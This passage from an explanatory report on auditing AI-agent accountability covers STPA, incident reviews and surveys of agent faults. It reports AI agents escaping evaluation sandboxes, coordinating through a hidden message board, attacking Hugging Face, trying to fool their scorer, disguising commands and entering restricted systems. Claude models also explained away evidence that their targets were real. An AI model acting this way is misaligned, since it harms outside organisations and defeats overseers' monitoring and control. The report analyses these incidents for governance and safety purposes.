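| Reviewer | Support supervisor | Approves results without the authority to change them |
| Coordinator | Product lead | Several people share responsibility, but nobody clearly takes it |
| Maintainer | Finance controller | Acts only after harm has occurred, so prevention has no owner |

The second and third predictions fit quite well. The product lead and the vendor rely on each other to test new versions, and the finance controller discovers the split refund after the money has gone. The first is less accurate, because the supervisor can reject a large refund, and the problem is that split refunds never reach the supervisor's queue.

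All 20 combinations in the table contain a gap, so looking one up gives auditors a question to investigate but can never show that an arrangement is sound. The table also includes only people who run or oversee the system, which leaves out the customer whose valid claim the agent refuses.

The fourth step is probably the most useful for an audit, because it can pair a person's duty with the technical means to perform it. In the paper's example, a paralegal approves contract changes that an AI system suggests but cannot see why it suggested them. One requirement is that the paralegal check the evidence for each change, and another is that the system display its sources and its confidence. Without the second requirement, the paralegal would be an owner in name only.

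#### The user study

Mao and colleagues tested the method with 24 people, 17 of them students. Each participant wrote requirements for two hospital systems, using a standard requirements method for one and the new method for the other. One system helps doctors plan treatment, and the other sends patients summaries after they leave hospital. Half the participants used the new method for the treatment system, and the other half used it for the summary system.

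Two experts then rated the results from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them. They scored separately, then discussed their differences and agreed on a final score. The participants also rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the new method was better.

| Quality | Experts: standard method | Experts: new method | Participants: new method is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.63 | 3.67 | 4.33 |
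| Consistency | 3.67 | 4.46 | 4.04 |
| Reasoning is easy to follow from step to step | 3.79 | 3.71 | 4.08 |
| Links between roles, gaps and requirements are on record | 3.67 | 4.46 | 4.46 |
| Feasibility | 3.75 | 3.96 | 3.63 |

The participants thought the new method made their work more complete, but the experts saw almost no difference in completeness. The method mainly improved consistency and the record of how each requirement related to a gap. These improvements would help someone review an audit, but they don't show that the method finds more gaps. A team's own impression also seems to be poor evidence that its audit is complete.

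The new method took 30.6 minutes on average, compared with 29.1 for the standard one. According to the procedure in the paper, everyone used the standard method first, so practice or tiredness may have affected their performance on the second task. Mao and colleagues have not yet tested the new method on real industrial projects. They acknowledge that an organisation can shift liability onto a designated reviewer no matter how clear its documents are.

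### What practitioners said in 2022

These studies mostly don't examine whether a company would let its staff do this work. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people who managed the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. The interviews took place between June and August 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

Interviewees described some familiar accountability problems. One product manager did not know whether the research team or the product managers should check that a test dataset was representative. Teams that assessed a component sometimes had no power to act on what they found. A programme manager said that teams that had to set their own standards worried, "If I'm wrong, am I liable?"

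The interviewers then introduced FMEA and STPA, spending about five minutes on each. Participants liked the structure of both. They valued STPA for starting with the people who could be harmed and for including the system's surroundings, but expected it to require more training and more cooperation between teams. FMEA was closer to what some of them already did.

They also doubted that their companies would adopt either method. Product teams earned recognition for launching features, and a risk assessment could delay a launch. One product manager thought that companies would have to hire a new type of person and change their incentives. STPA also requires a written model of the whole system, and it was difficult to get anyone to write one.

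Rismani and colleagues present these as first impressions because the participants had no expertise in safety engineering and did not do an analysis. An earlier study they summarise, based on interviews with eight people, reached the more pessimistic conclusion that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning systems.

Researchers have since applied STPA to language-model agents such as the calendar agent. But the organisational obstacles seem to remain, since even at Google most people who attended the STPA workshop did not go on to use the method.

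### Language models as analysts

A language model could do some of an analysis if staff lack the time. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that a small system with 20 control actions could produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, a diagram of an aircraft's braking system with lists of losses and hazards, and asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions and 49 of the loss scenarios correct and useful. Of the other unsafe control actions, they judged six correct but useless and five incorrect. In two earlier studies that Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite, at most about half of the model's output was correct.

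The score for loss scenarios looks too high. The list of hazards included some from other systems, such as a satellite and a nuclear power plant, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned those hazards. One described a satellite communication error that prevented the collection of scientific data. The judges accepted all 22, but engineers working on aircraft brakes would presumably reject most of them. If none of the 22 counted as accepted, the score would fall from 49 to 27 out of 50.

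The example also came from the *STPA Handbook*, which may have been in the model's training data. The scores count how many of the model's entries were right and don't account for hazards it missed.

#### A tool that analyses itself

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool to prevent some omissions. The model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary software then lists every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, and the model must fill in each one or explain why it does not apply. But the model can still leave a controller out of the control structure. If it left out the refund agent's vendor, the software's list would not cover new versions.

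The researchers then applied STPA to the tool itself, a step they call "meta-STPA". The hazards included sending out a report with unresolved errors and letting a tampered system description steer the analysis. Of the 29 resulting rules, 21 cover the content of an analysis, such as not inventing safety standards, and eight cover the software around the model, such as logging every request.

The rules were tested with 20 requests designed to provoke a bad analysis, for example by tempting the model to make up a citation. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average safety score rose from 1.03 without rules to 1.85 with the 21 content rules. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest raised it only to 1.05. Adding the other eight rules had no measurable effect, but these mostly govern logs and exports, which the requests did not test.

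Tetteh and colleagues also had five models analyse an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, while Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. Repeated runs of the same model usually gave similar totals, so a retailer that ran GPT-4o three times might wrongly conclude that its list was complete. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may be more thorough.

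The researchers had trouble measuring how much the models agreed. They first matched entries by identifier, which showed total disagreement even when two models had described the same controller in different words. They then counted shared words, but a method based on meaning gave match rates 43 to 61 percentage points higher for most kinds of entry. Anyone comparing audit tables from human teams would face the same problem.

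When the tool analysed itself, a stronger set of rules at first seemed to make the models mention more of the eight safeguards. In a more controlled test, however, the models mentioned six safeguards with no rules and three with the full set. Further repeats suggested that much of the variation was noise. The models also mentioned more safeguards when the tool's description was longer, with all eight mentioned for a 490-word version and four for a 66-word version of the same design. The number of rows in an AI-written audit may therefore partly reflect how much text the model received.

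No safety engineers independently scored the analyses or the test responses, so the study doesn't show how the tool compares with an experienced human analyst.

### Who answers for an audit that a model wrote

Tetteh and colleagues say that a qualified reviewer must stay involved, because the model can miss failures specific to a field or misjudge their severity. Their tool blocks PDF and email copies of a report that contains known errors unless an engineer gives a written reason, which the tool records. It also logs which model produced each part of the report. These records would help directors or a court question the reviewer.

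One of the tool's rules requires every safety constraint to name a responsible "controller or actor". This is too weak for an accountability audit, because a controller can be software. For example, "The payment tool shall reject a second refund on the same order" would satisfy the rule without making anyone answerable. The retailer would also have to name a responsible person or organisation in each constraint.

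The reviewer can also become a nominal owner. Checking 183 unsafe control actions at two minutes each would take about six hours, not counting the loss scenarios. A product lead with one afternoon could sign the audit but not really review it. The reviewer should write a short list of likely failures before seeing the model's version, to help spot missing entries. Using a model from a different vendor than the refund agent's would also be wise, since a model may miss its own weaknesses.

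The audit could have a row in its own table for the scenario in which the model leaves out a serious failure and the reviewer does not notice. A second team might detect this before launch, and the product lead could delay the launch until someone had completed the table. Whoever signed the audit would answer to the directors. The reviewer's own list, dated before the model's, would be evidence that a person had looked for what was missing.

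## Reviews of AI incidents: what is learned after a failure

In an incident review, investigators establish what happened in a failure or near miss, and why. A review can supply failure scenarios that nobody imagined during design. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published unusually detailed reviews of agents that had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The reviews also reveal much about who saw the warnings and who could have acted on them.

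### How a review works

Investigators secure the records, reconstruct the order of events and then look for causes beyond the last mistake. Aviation has a standard scheme for classifying these causes, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which has four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions behind them, unsafe supervision, and the influence of the organisation. An investigator who finds that a pilot misread an instrument must therefore also ask who supervised the pilot.

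Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt this kind of analysis to AI. They distinguish three kinds of cause:

- System factors are choices made while developing the agent. They include the training data, the learning methods, the standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools.
- Contextual factors belong to a particular use: how someone defined the task, which tools the agent had and what information it met.
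- Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. They come closest to the harm, but the other two kinds of cause give rise to them.

Investigators need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the tools to determine which causes contributed to a failure. The table applies the scheme to the split refund and roughly matches each cause with the most useful record.

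| Kind of cause | In the split-refund case | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | The software applies the limit to single payments | Documentation of the harness, and a copy to test |
| Contextual factor | The payment tool accepts several payments on one order | The tool's settings and permissions |
| Cognitive error | The agent treats the limit as an obstacle to get round | Activity logs, including the model's written reasoning |

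Different firms may hold these records; the vendor may have the model's reasoning, for instance, while the retailer has the payment logs. Public incident databases usually contain neither, because companies contribute voluntarily and the details can be sensitive. Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to keep such records and give them to investigators on request. Before launch, the retailer's auditors could check that the records are kept and available by asking for the complete record of one test refund.

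Even a developer with full access to its own system may be unable to determine why it failed. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause this.

The scheme's three categories describe the agent and its surroundings. None is specifically for supervision or management, which make up two of the four levels in the aviation scheme. This is a drawback for an accountability audit because if the finance controller noticed the split refunds and did nothing for a week, an investigator would have no obvious place to record that. Auditors should also ask who knew about the problem and who could have acted on it.

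### OpenAI: warnings that did not stop the test

To measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, OpenAI ran them as agents in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they left notes for one another in a shared service for installing software, escaped the sandboxes through it, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

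The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | What people saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report describes no shutdown |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool detects port scanning, a search for ways into other machines; responders trace it to the evaluation and find the message board | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
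| July 5 | After the service crashes, responders find that intruders have administrator access | They take it offline, revoke credentials and rebuild it |
| July 7 | | Evaluations resume |
| July 11–13 | OpenAI does not detect the attack on Hugging Face | |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI contacts it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| July 19 | An alert reports unusual use of credentials | Responders begin stopping the runs |
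| July 20 | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI makes the connection and tells Hugging Face |

OpenAI's account of June 27 gives no reason for the advice to continue. One possible explanation is that the agents had been told to hack, so port scanning looked like part of the exercise. Detection worked, since the responders identified both the evaluation and the message board two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. It is less clear who decided to continue, because the on-call staff only "advised" and the report does not identify anyone who received the advice.

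On-call responders at the company had found the message board eight days before July 5, but the leaders in charge of the response that day either did not know about it or did not grasp its importance. They repaired the flaw they could see and let the evaluations restart. By July 8 the agents had built a new message board and regained access to the internet.

Stopping the agents also took time after people decided to do it. On July 19, responders began ending the runs about five and a half hours after the first alert. OpenAI reported that the model family was shut down by July 23, but found another copy still running on July 29. It is now building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company. Even if someone had ordered a stop in June, it might have taken a long time to carry out.

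OpenAI's new rules address these problems fairly directly. They are meant to specify which teams must respond, who can pause or end a run, who approves a restart and who coordinates notice to outsiders. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default on June 27, when the run continued unless someone made a case for stopping it.

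OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be generous, because the company improved its monitors using lessons from the incident. Staff already had a warning two weeks before the breach, so another alert would have helped only if it had led someone to stop the run.

### What the outside investigators could examine

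OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack.

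OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt by the agents to cheat by finding solutions online. METR, an outside reviewer, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. A company that accepted only OpenAI's explanation might hide the answers better but leave the scorer exposed.

METR also found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran, though only on a small scale. OpenAI reports that the tampering attempts it observed did not affect the logs its graders and monitors see. Reviewers should still prefer records that the agent cannot alter. For the refund agent, the bank's record of payments would be more reliable than the agent's own description of them.

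METR's investigation reveals little about the people involved. OpenAI limited it to the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the observation in late May. OpenAI's own investigation process and planned repairs were also out of scope, and nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. METR could therefore explain why agents joined the attack, but not why staff let the evaluation continue.

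METR's working relationship with OpenAI also had some influence. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. METR acknowledges that it worried its work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this worry affected some judgement calls in drafting, but it stands by its conclusions. By Bovens's definition, METR was at best half a forum, because it could question OpenAI about some of its conduct but could impose no consequences beyond publicity, over which OpenAI had some control.

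### Anthropic: two companies and an open connection

Anthropic began checking its own tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its incident. By the next day it had identified three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. All three involved test environments from an outside firm, Irregular. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but the models did have it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. Neither company knew about the open connection until July.

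Either company could have found the problem by testing the connections before each evaluation, watching the logs as it ran, or reading more of the transcripts afterwards. None of these checks requires understanding how a model works internally. Of the real cases, this one comes closest to mutual reliance, although Anthropic does not specify what each company expected the other to check.

Anthropic follows the custom of a "blameless postmortem", in which reviewers look for causes without assigning fault. It is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This probably encourages frankness, and it avoids shifting blame onto a smaller supplier, but it leaves unclear which duties, if any, Irregular failed to perform. Irregular replied publicly, in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, that such risks require "closer cooperation across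 the AI ecosystem".

A month later the duties became more specific. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company acknowledges that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It now asks outside evaluators to:

- verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed
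- confirm that the task is possible, since agents facing an impossible one tend to look for other routes
- tell the model what it must not touch
- monitor each run live, and end it and alert a person if the model leaves the agreed scope

An audit table could have one row for each of these duties, with Irregular listed as responsible for detecting and stopping problems. The table would still need a separate row for Anthropic's duty to check that evaluators do what they agreed to do.

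#### The incident that the first review missed

The July review covered 141,006 test runs, but its search for relevant transcripts, which relied on an AI agent, missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation by METR, and identified a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further cases of similar severity.

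Raftari (2026) concludes in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* that "an audit is only as credible as its coverage". The retailer could easily make a similar mistake. If it looked for abuse of the limit by reviewing every refund above 200 pounds, it would miss all the split ones. The outside investigators also helped before their investigation began, because Anthropic had to assemble a fuller set of records for them.

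Anthropic changed its explanation too. In July it accepted that the models had believed their targets were simulated, and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September it considered that explanation too trusting. Its researchers had restarted one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the original run and given it clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

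Some of Anthropic's newer monitors would still have missed this incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify it as having no real stakes. The retailer's monitor in the fault tree had much the same weakness, because a photograph that misled the agent could also mislead the monitor.

#### A similar case at Google

Irregular also ran an evaluation in May in which Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real organisations. According to Google, the model stopped in all three cases and the organisations were notified. Raftari found no public technical report, and cites press coverage in which Google said it had not initially disclosed the incidents because it judged the organisations had suffered no damage.

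Anthropic's earliest known incident with Irregular's environments happened in January, four months before Google's. If someone had noticed it then and warned Irregular's other clients, those clients could have checked their connections. The two incidents may have had different technical causes, so a warning might not have prevented Google's. Still, a supplier that serves several developers is well placed to pass on such warnings, and auditors could check whether its contract requires it to.

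### The Medicare portal: a delay in telling anyone

In June 2026 an OpenAI model researching Australian health costs entered non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) dates the access to June 18 and OpenAI's notice to the responsible agency to September 10, 84 days later. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's response when the government revealed the incident.

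OpenAI and the Australian government disagree about what the model did. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI says the model accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names, while Albanese says it also wrote files to a government server. Investigators were still examining that allegation in September. Neither side had found evidence that the model accessed personal records.

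The 84 days include both the time OpenAI took to notice the access and the time it then took to tell Australia. The first delay calls for better monitoring, and the second for a named person with a deadline. OpenAI was capable of acting quickly, since it had told Hugging Face on the same day it made the connection. But by then Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was looking for the culprit.

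Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports emails and texts that reveal delays within the Australian government, in addition to OpenAI's own. After a company tells an agency, someone at the agency still has to tell ministers and the public.

### What an audit could have seen beforehand

The table below applies the audit table's questions to each case except the Google one, about which too little is public. Its entries are inferences from the published accounts, not findings of the reviews.

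| Case | Weak cell visible beforehand | Question that might have exposed it | What only hindsight supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | "Who can stop it" has a nominal entry | Who may stop an evaluation or refuse to restart it, and have they ever practised? | Agents in separate runs would coordinate through a service for installing software |
| Anthropic and Irregular | "Who detects it" is empty | Which company tests that the environment is offline, and when did it last do so? | How far a model would explain away signs that its targets were real |
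| Medicare portal | The table has no column for telling those affected | Who tells an outside organisation, and how soon? | A question about health costs would lead an agent into a restricted part of a government portal |

The Anthropic row is the most convincing. An auditor who asked the two companies separately would probably have found that neither could show a recent test. The check takes little effort, and a sandbox with an open connection is an obvious failure scenario.

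The OpenAI row is less certain. The company had monitoring, on-call staff and an incident process, so an auditor filling in the table in April could have put a name in every cell. The weakness appears only when someone asks what would justify stopping a test that is supposed to involve hacking. Auditors might have revealed it with a rehearsal, for example by giving the on-call staff a realistic alert and seeing whether anyone felt entitled to end the run.

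"An agent in a hacking test reaches a system outside the test" is a natural scenario for auditors to write down, and they would not have needed to foresee the message board to do so. The scenario is enough for them to ask who would notice, who would stop the run and who would have to be told before a restart. The details learned after the incident matter more to engineers deciding what to repair than to auditors deciding who is accountable.

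The audit table is partly at fault in the Medicare case. It has columns for detecting, stopping, repairing and answering, but a company could fill in all of them without telling the victim. Adding a column for "who tells those affected, and by when" would fix this. The retailer would need it too, because a customer whose claim the agent wrongly refused may never learn that the retailer has found the error.

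The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents also bear on when an audit should happen. The agents did their damage during tests, and the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was an internal one OpenAI never intended to release. Both companies had stronger safeguards on their released products than on these evaluations. An audit shortly before release would have come too late for the tests and would not have covered the internal model. The audit needs separate rows for the test environment, completed before the first run.

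### "Rogue agents" or management decisions?

The reviews have provoked a dispute about language. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to describing the agents as "rogue", "autonomous" or "misaligned". They argue that a model's behaviour results from human processes and decisions. They prefer "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of safeguards, for which a company can be held accountable. In their view, investigators who start from the model's behaviour "risk building the company's defense for it".

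Nguyen and colleagues' evidence is a 64-day timeline, from the first observation on May 26 to the discovery of the last running copy on July 29. At several points, OpenAI's staff could have stopped the evaluation and did not. The timeline is persuasive, but it makes the June 27 decision look worse than it was because it attaches the figures of 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages to that date. METR counted those on the later message board, between July 8 and July 13, so the on-call staff in June had less evidence to act on.

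Singh (2026) argues in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that different teams each saw part of the problem: researchers saw odd behaviour, security staff saw suspicious network activity, and infrastructure staff saw a crashed service. Each team's evidence suggested a different response, and nobody put the evidence together. When the service came back, restarting the evaluations seemed like a return to normal.

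Singh compares this with the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. NASA had repeatedly judged technical problems to be manageable, and each decision to proceed made the next one easier. Singh therefore wants a safety team that can refuse a restart even after engineers have repaired the fault. Singh also wants a written record of the reasons whenever work resumes, so that a later forum can question them.

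The companies' accounts accept part of the criticism, though they appeared before both articles and so are not direct replies. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the models' actions misaligned and traces them to patterns such as cheating on tasks and refusing to give up. It also lists weaknesses in how staff escalated early warnings and acknowledges that the company's reasoning monitors did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI says its product safeguards can make such attacks more than 100 times less likely, which is reassuring about its products but makes the decision to test without those safeguards more important.

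In July, Anthropic gave an operational explanation for the incidents. By September, it gave more weight to the model, but it still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

Much of the dispute is resolved if the two explanations answer different questions. Research on the models' behaviour helps to predict what could go wrong. Anthropic's experiments, for instance, suggest that telling a model its target is real may not be enough to stop it, which a study of management alone would have missed. But this research can't identify who should have acted. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a proposal from METR whose central questions concern the agents' "motives". OpenAI's directors would learn nothing about June 27 from an investigation limited to those questions.

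The critics have a stronger case about who should answer for a failure. Matthias argued that people are not responsible for what they could not foresee. Each warning that reaches someone with authority therefore narrows the responsibility gap. In early May, OpenAI could perhaps have said that it could not foresee agents cooperating through an installation service. It could not say so as easily after June 27, because its own responders had described the behaviour.

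### How far to trust a review

Incident reviews are the best source of scenarios that analysts would not have thought of themselves. Few people would have predicted that agents might fail by leaving notes for one another in folder names. The retailer can now ask whether two copies of its refund agent could pass information through the notes field of the order database, and who would notice if they did.

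Outsiders learn only about the failures that companies disclose. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* notes that US federal law does not require developers to report on internal models or incidents. Google's case became public about four months after it happened, and Anthropic might not have looked for its own incidents in July if OpenAI had not disclosed one. The published cases are therefore probably not typical. They also can't show how often unclear authority to stop a test leads to harm, because nobody writes reviews of the evaluations in which the same arrangement caused no trouble.

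Most of the evidence also comes from the companies involved. Nguyen and colleagues count only four main sources on the Hugging Face incident: OpenAI's report, its conference presentation, METR's investigation and a blog post by Hugging Face. OpenAI produced two of these and set the terms of a third. Outside lawyers took part in OpenAI's response, and a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have since opened inquiries. A company that may face such inquiries has reason to word its account carefully. OpenAI's admissions against its own interest, such as its account of June 27, therefore deserve more trust than its estimates of how well its new safeguards would have worked.

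The official inquiries may eventually explain the decisions that METR could not examine. They can cover management as well as models, and some can impose or trigger penalties, which makes them full accountability forums.

A review usually comes after harm, but it can also follow a near miss. Ezell and colleagues designed their scheme to cover both, and OpenAI had at least two near misses before the attack on Hugging Face. On July 5 its staff investigated how the agents had gained control of the service. If they had also asked who had seen this behaviour before, they might have found the colleagues who knew about the message board. The retailer could hold a short review after every night alert, including false alarms, and ask the on-call engineer what they saw, whom they told and whether they thought they were allowed to stop the payments.

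## Surveys of deployed agents and of firms that must name accountable people

Incident reviews describe a few failures in detail. Researchers have also reviewed the public documents and bug reports of many agent systems to learn which weaknesses are common. British banks have had to name accountable people since 2016, so there is large-scale experience with that practice too.

### What public documents reveal

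In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about systems that act through tools. The documents were 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. For each one, Shi and DiFranzo recorded how clearly a reader could see the main functions of the harness.

| Function | What a clear description had to include | Clear | Partial | Unclear or absent |
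|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool mediation | The tools, files or systems through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Monitoring traces | A history of what the agent did | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Checkpoint placement | A pause or review before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 16 |
| Validator independence | A checker separate from the agent, or one using different evidence | 4 | 36 | 22 |
| Recovery | A way to undo, pause, compensate for or repair an outside effect | 2 | 38 | 22 |
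| Contestability | A way for a person to challenge an action and have it reviewed | 1 | 28 | 34 |

Three rows add up to 62 because the function did not apply to one of the documents.

The "partial" column shows that most documents mentioned human review, checking or rollback, but they rarely explained when the review happened or which effects someone could undo. A general promise to keep a human "in the loop" counted as partial unless the document gave the timing and the kind of action. Retrying a failed task did not count as recovery, since a retry does not undo effects such as an email that has already been sent.

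The pattern was similar in both kinds of source. Checkpoints were clear in 5 of the 46 papers and 1 of the 17 other documents. The only clear case of contestability was a general design framework for AI that people can challenge, which did not describe a working agent.

The study measures only what is publicly documented. A company may handle complaints through its terms of service or an internal procedure, and a research paper about tool use is unlikely to describe either. Shi and DiFranzo also chose documents that described in detail how a system runs, so the sample is not representative. Only one person did the coding. The counts can't show how many deployed agents lack a checkpoint.

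A clearly described control may still not work. The refund agent's documents would probably pass the test for checkpoints, even though the agent can avoid the supervisor by splitting a payment.

The results are most useful to buyers. A retailer that read only public material would probably learn what an agent can do and what it logs, but would have to ask the vendor how to stop it, who checks it and how to reverse its mistakes.

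### Following one action from permission to complaint

Shi and DiFranzo propose following a single consequential action through seven stages. The right-hand column applies their questions to the refund agent.

| Stage | Question | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who authorised the action, and within what limits? | Product lead authorised small refunds, but nobody specified whether the limit covers a payment or an order |
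| Action | Which change had the consequence? | Three payments of 180 pounds |
| Trace | What evidence links the request to the effect? | Payment records, if they include the order number |
| Checkpoint | Where could someone still stop it? | Supervisor queue, which the payments never enter |
| Validation | What independent evidence checks it? | None before the money leaves |
| Recovery | Who can repair the effect, and how? | Finance controller, by asking for the money back |
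| Contestation | How can an affected person get a review? | No route for a customer whose claim the agent refuses |

The stages must be linked for each action. A system might have a checkpoint for deleting files but none for sending messages, or a complaints office whose staff cannot find the action a complaint is about. A list of features would miss both problems. Shi and DiFranzo suggest answering the questions for each class of action before deployment, and again for an individual action after something goes wrong.

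The path is a useful supplement to the audit table, which has no column for permission or independent checking. It also draws attention to people who never used the agent. If one person books a trip for two and the agent cancels it, the second traveller cannot see the conversation or the log. Shi and DiFranzo would give each action an identifier that an affected person can quote. The retailer could put a reference number on every refusal, as long as staff can look it up and reopen the claim.

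They also recommend stronger checks before actions that are harder to repair. This seems sensible, but they have not tested the path on a working system or shown that it prevents harm.

### Faults in 40 agent projects

Bug reports show what went wrong, which product documents usually do not. For *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) collected resolved bug reports and accepted code changes from 40 popular open-source projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They removed irrelevant items with keyword searches and a language model, leaving 13,602. The model's classifications matched those of human reviewers on about 85% of a small sample, so some of the remaining items are probably not faults.

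The researchers classified only 385 items by hand. They drew these at random while preserving the mix of project types. Two researchers worked through the sample in batches of 25. The categories were developed from the reports instead of a fixed list, which produced 34 types of fault in four groups. The group totals add up to 370, which is 15 fewer than the sample.

| Group | Faults | Largest category | Example |
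|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and reliability | 155 | Dependencies and environment (72) | Installation fails because a required library does not support Windows |
| Reasoning and control | 86 | Interaction with the language model (48) | The software reports the wrong number of tokens, the units of text that a model processes |
| Context and memory | 67 | Interpreting input (59) | The program crashes when it receives nothing instead of the values it expected |
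| Tools and outside systems | 62 | Files, storage and databases (21) | A search fails because the database settings are wrong |

A component-by-component table would list many of these faults, but it could easily miss the largest category. IMDA's inventory of agent components omits the software libraries and operating system an agent runs on, so an auditor who started from it would need to add a row for them.

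Faults between components are harder to list. The most common root cause, with 101 cases, was a mismatch between the data format one component produced and the format another required. Suppose an outside payment service starts requiring amounts in pence while the retailer's payment tool still sends them in pounds. A customer owed 150 pounds would receive 1.50 pounds. Each component works as documented, so separate rows for the tool and the service might show no fault. The auditors need a row for the connection, with an owner who reads the service's change notices and tests a payment after each change.

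Many of the faults matter less for accountability because they are obvious. If a program will not install, its developers find out before it can harm a customer. The more worrying cases are among the 47 faults in handling failures and writing robust code. In one, a database project failed to report errors during a deletion, so nobody could have repaired the result or answered for it until someone noticed.

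The taxonomy has no separate category for failures of human approval. Shah and colleagues also surveyed 145 developers, and 122 said the taxonomy broadly matched their experience. But one developer described work that gets stuck waiting for approval because the software fails to trigger the next step. Another reported outputs that look correct but are logically wrong, which also describes the split refund.

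The source of the data partly explains these omissions. Of the 385 items, 234 came from frameworks for building agents and only 37 from finished applications. A framework's developers don't know whether a retailer's on-call engineer may stop payments, and they can't grant that permission by changing their code. Bug reports can therefore supply technical rows for an audit table, but not organisational ones.

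### Records that can support a judgement

When a failure does occur, someone has to reconstruct it. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five conditions that an agent's records must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible judgement:

- Action recoverability: the records show what the agent did in enough detail to reconstruct it.
- Lifecycle coverage: they include the context, such as blocked attempts, retries and approvals.
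- Policy checkability: they contain the facts needed to decide whether an action broke a rule.
- Responsibility attribution: they trace the action back through each delegation.
- Evidence integrity: nobody can alter them unnoticed.

The second condition matters when an agent sends an email after a safety check has blocked an earlier version. If the log shows only the final message, an auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected the problem or got around the check.

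On the third condition, Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a fact that the relevant records omit, an auditor cannot decide whether the agent followed the rule, however much else the system logs. Suppose the retailer requires approval whenever the total refunded on an order exceeds 200 pounds. If the payment records lack order numbers, three payments of 180 pounds might be one violation or three proper refunds. Before launch, the auditors could check that the records contain every fact each rule depends on.

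Nian and colleagues report three sets of measurements. In one, a scan of six open-source agent projects found 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them critical. Poor security can make records untrustworthy, but the scan did not test the records themselves, so this evidence is indirect.

The second set is more encouraging. Software that checked each tool call before it ran, and kept signed records, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, so speed is a poor reason not to keep such records. It blocked all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. However, it only partly met the condition on responsibility, because it recorded what made the call and in which session, but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

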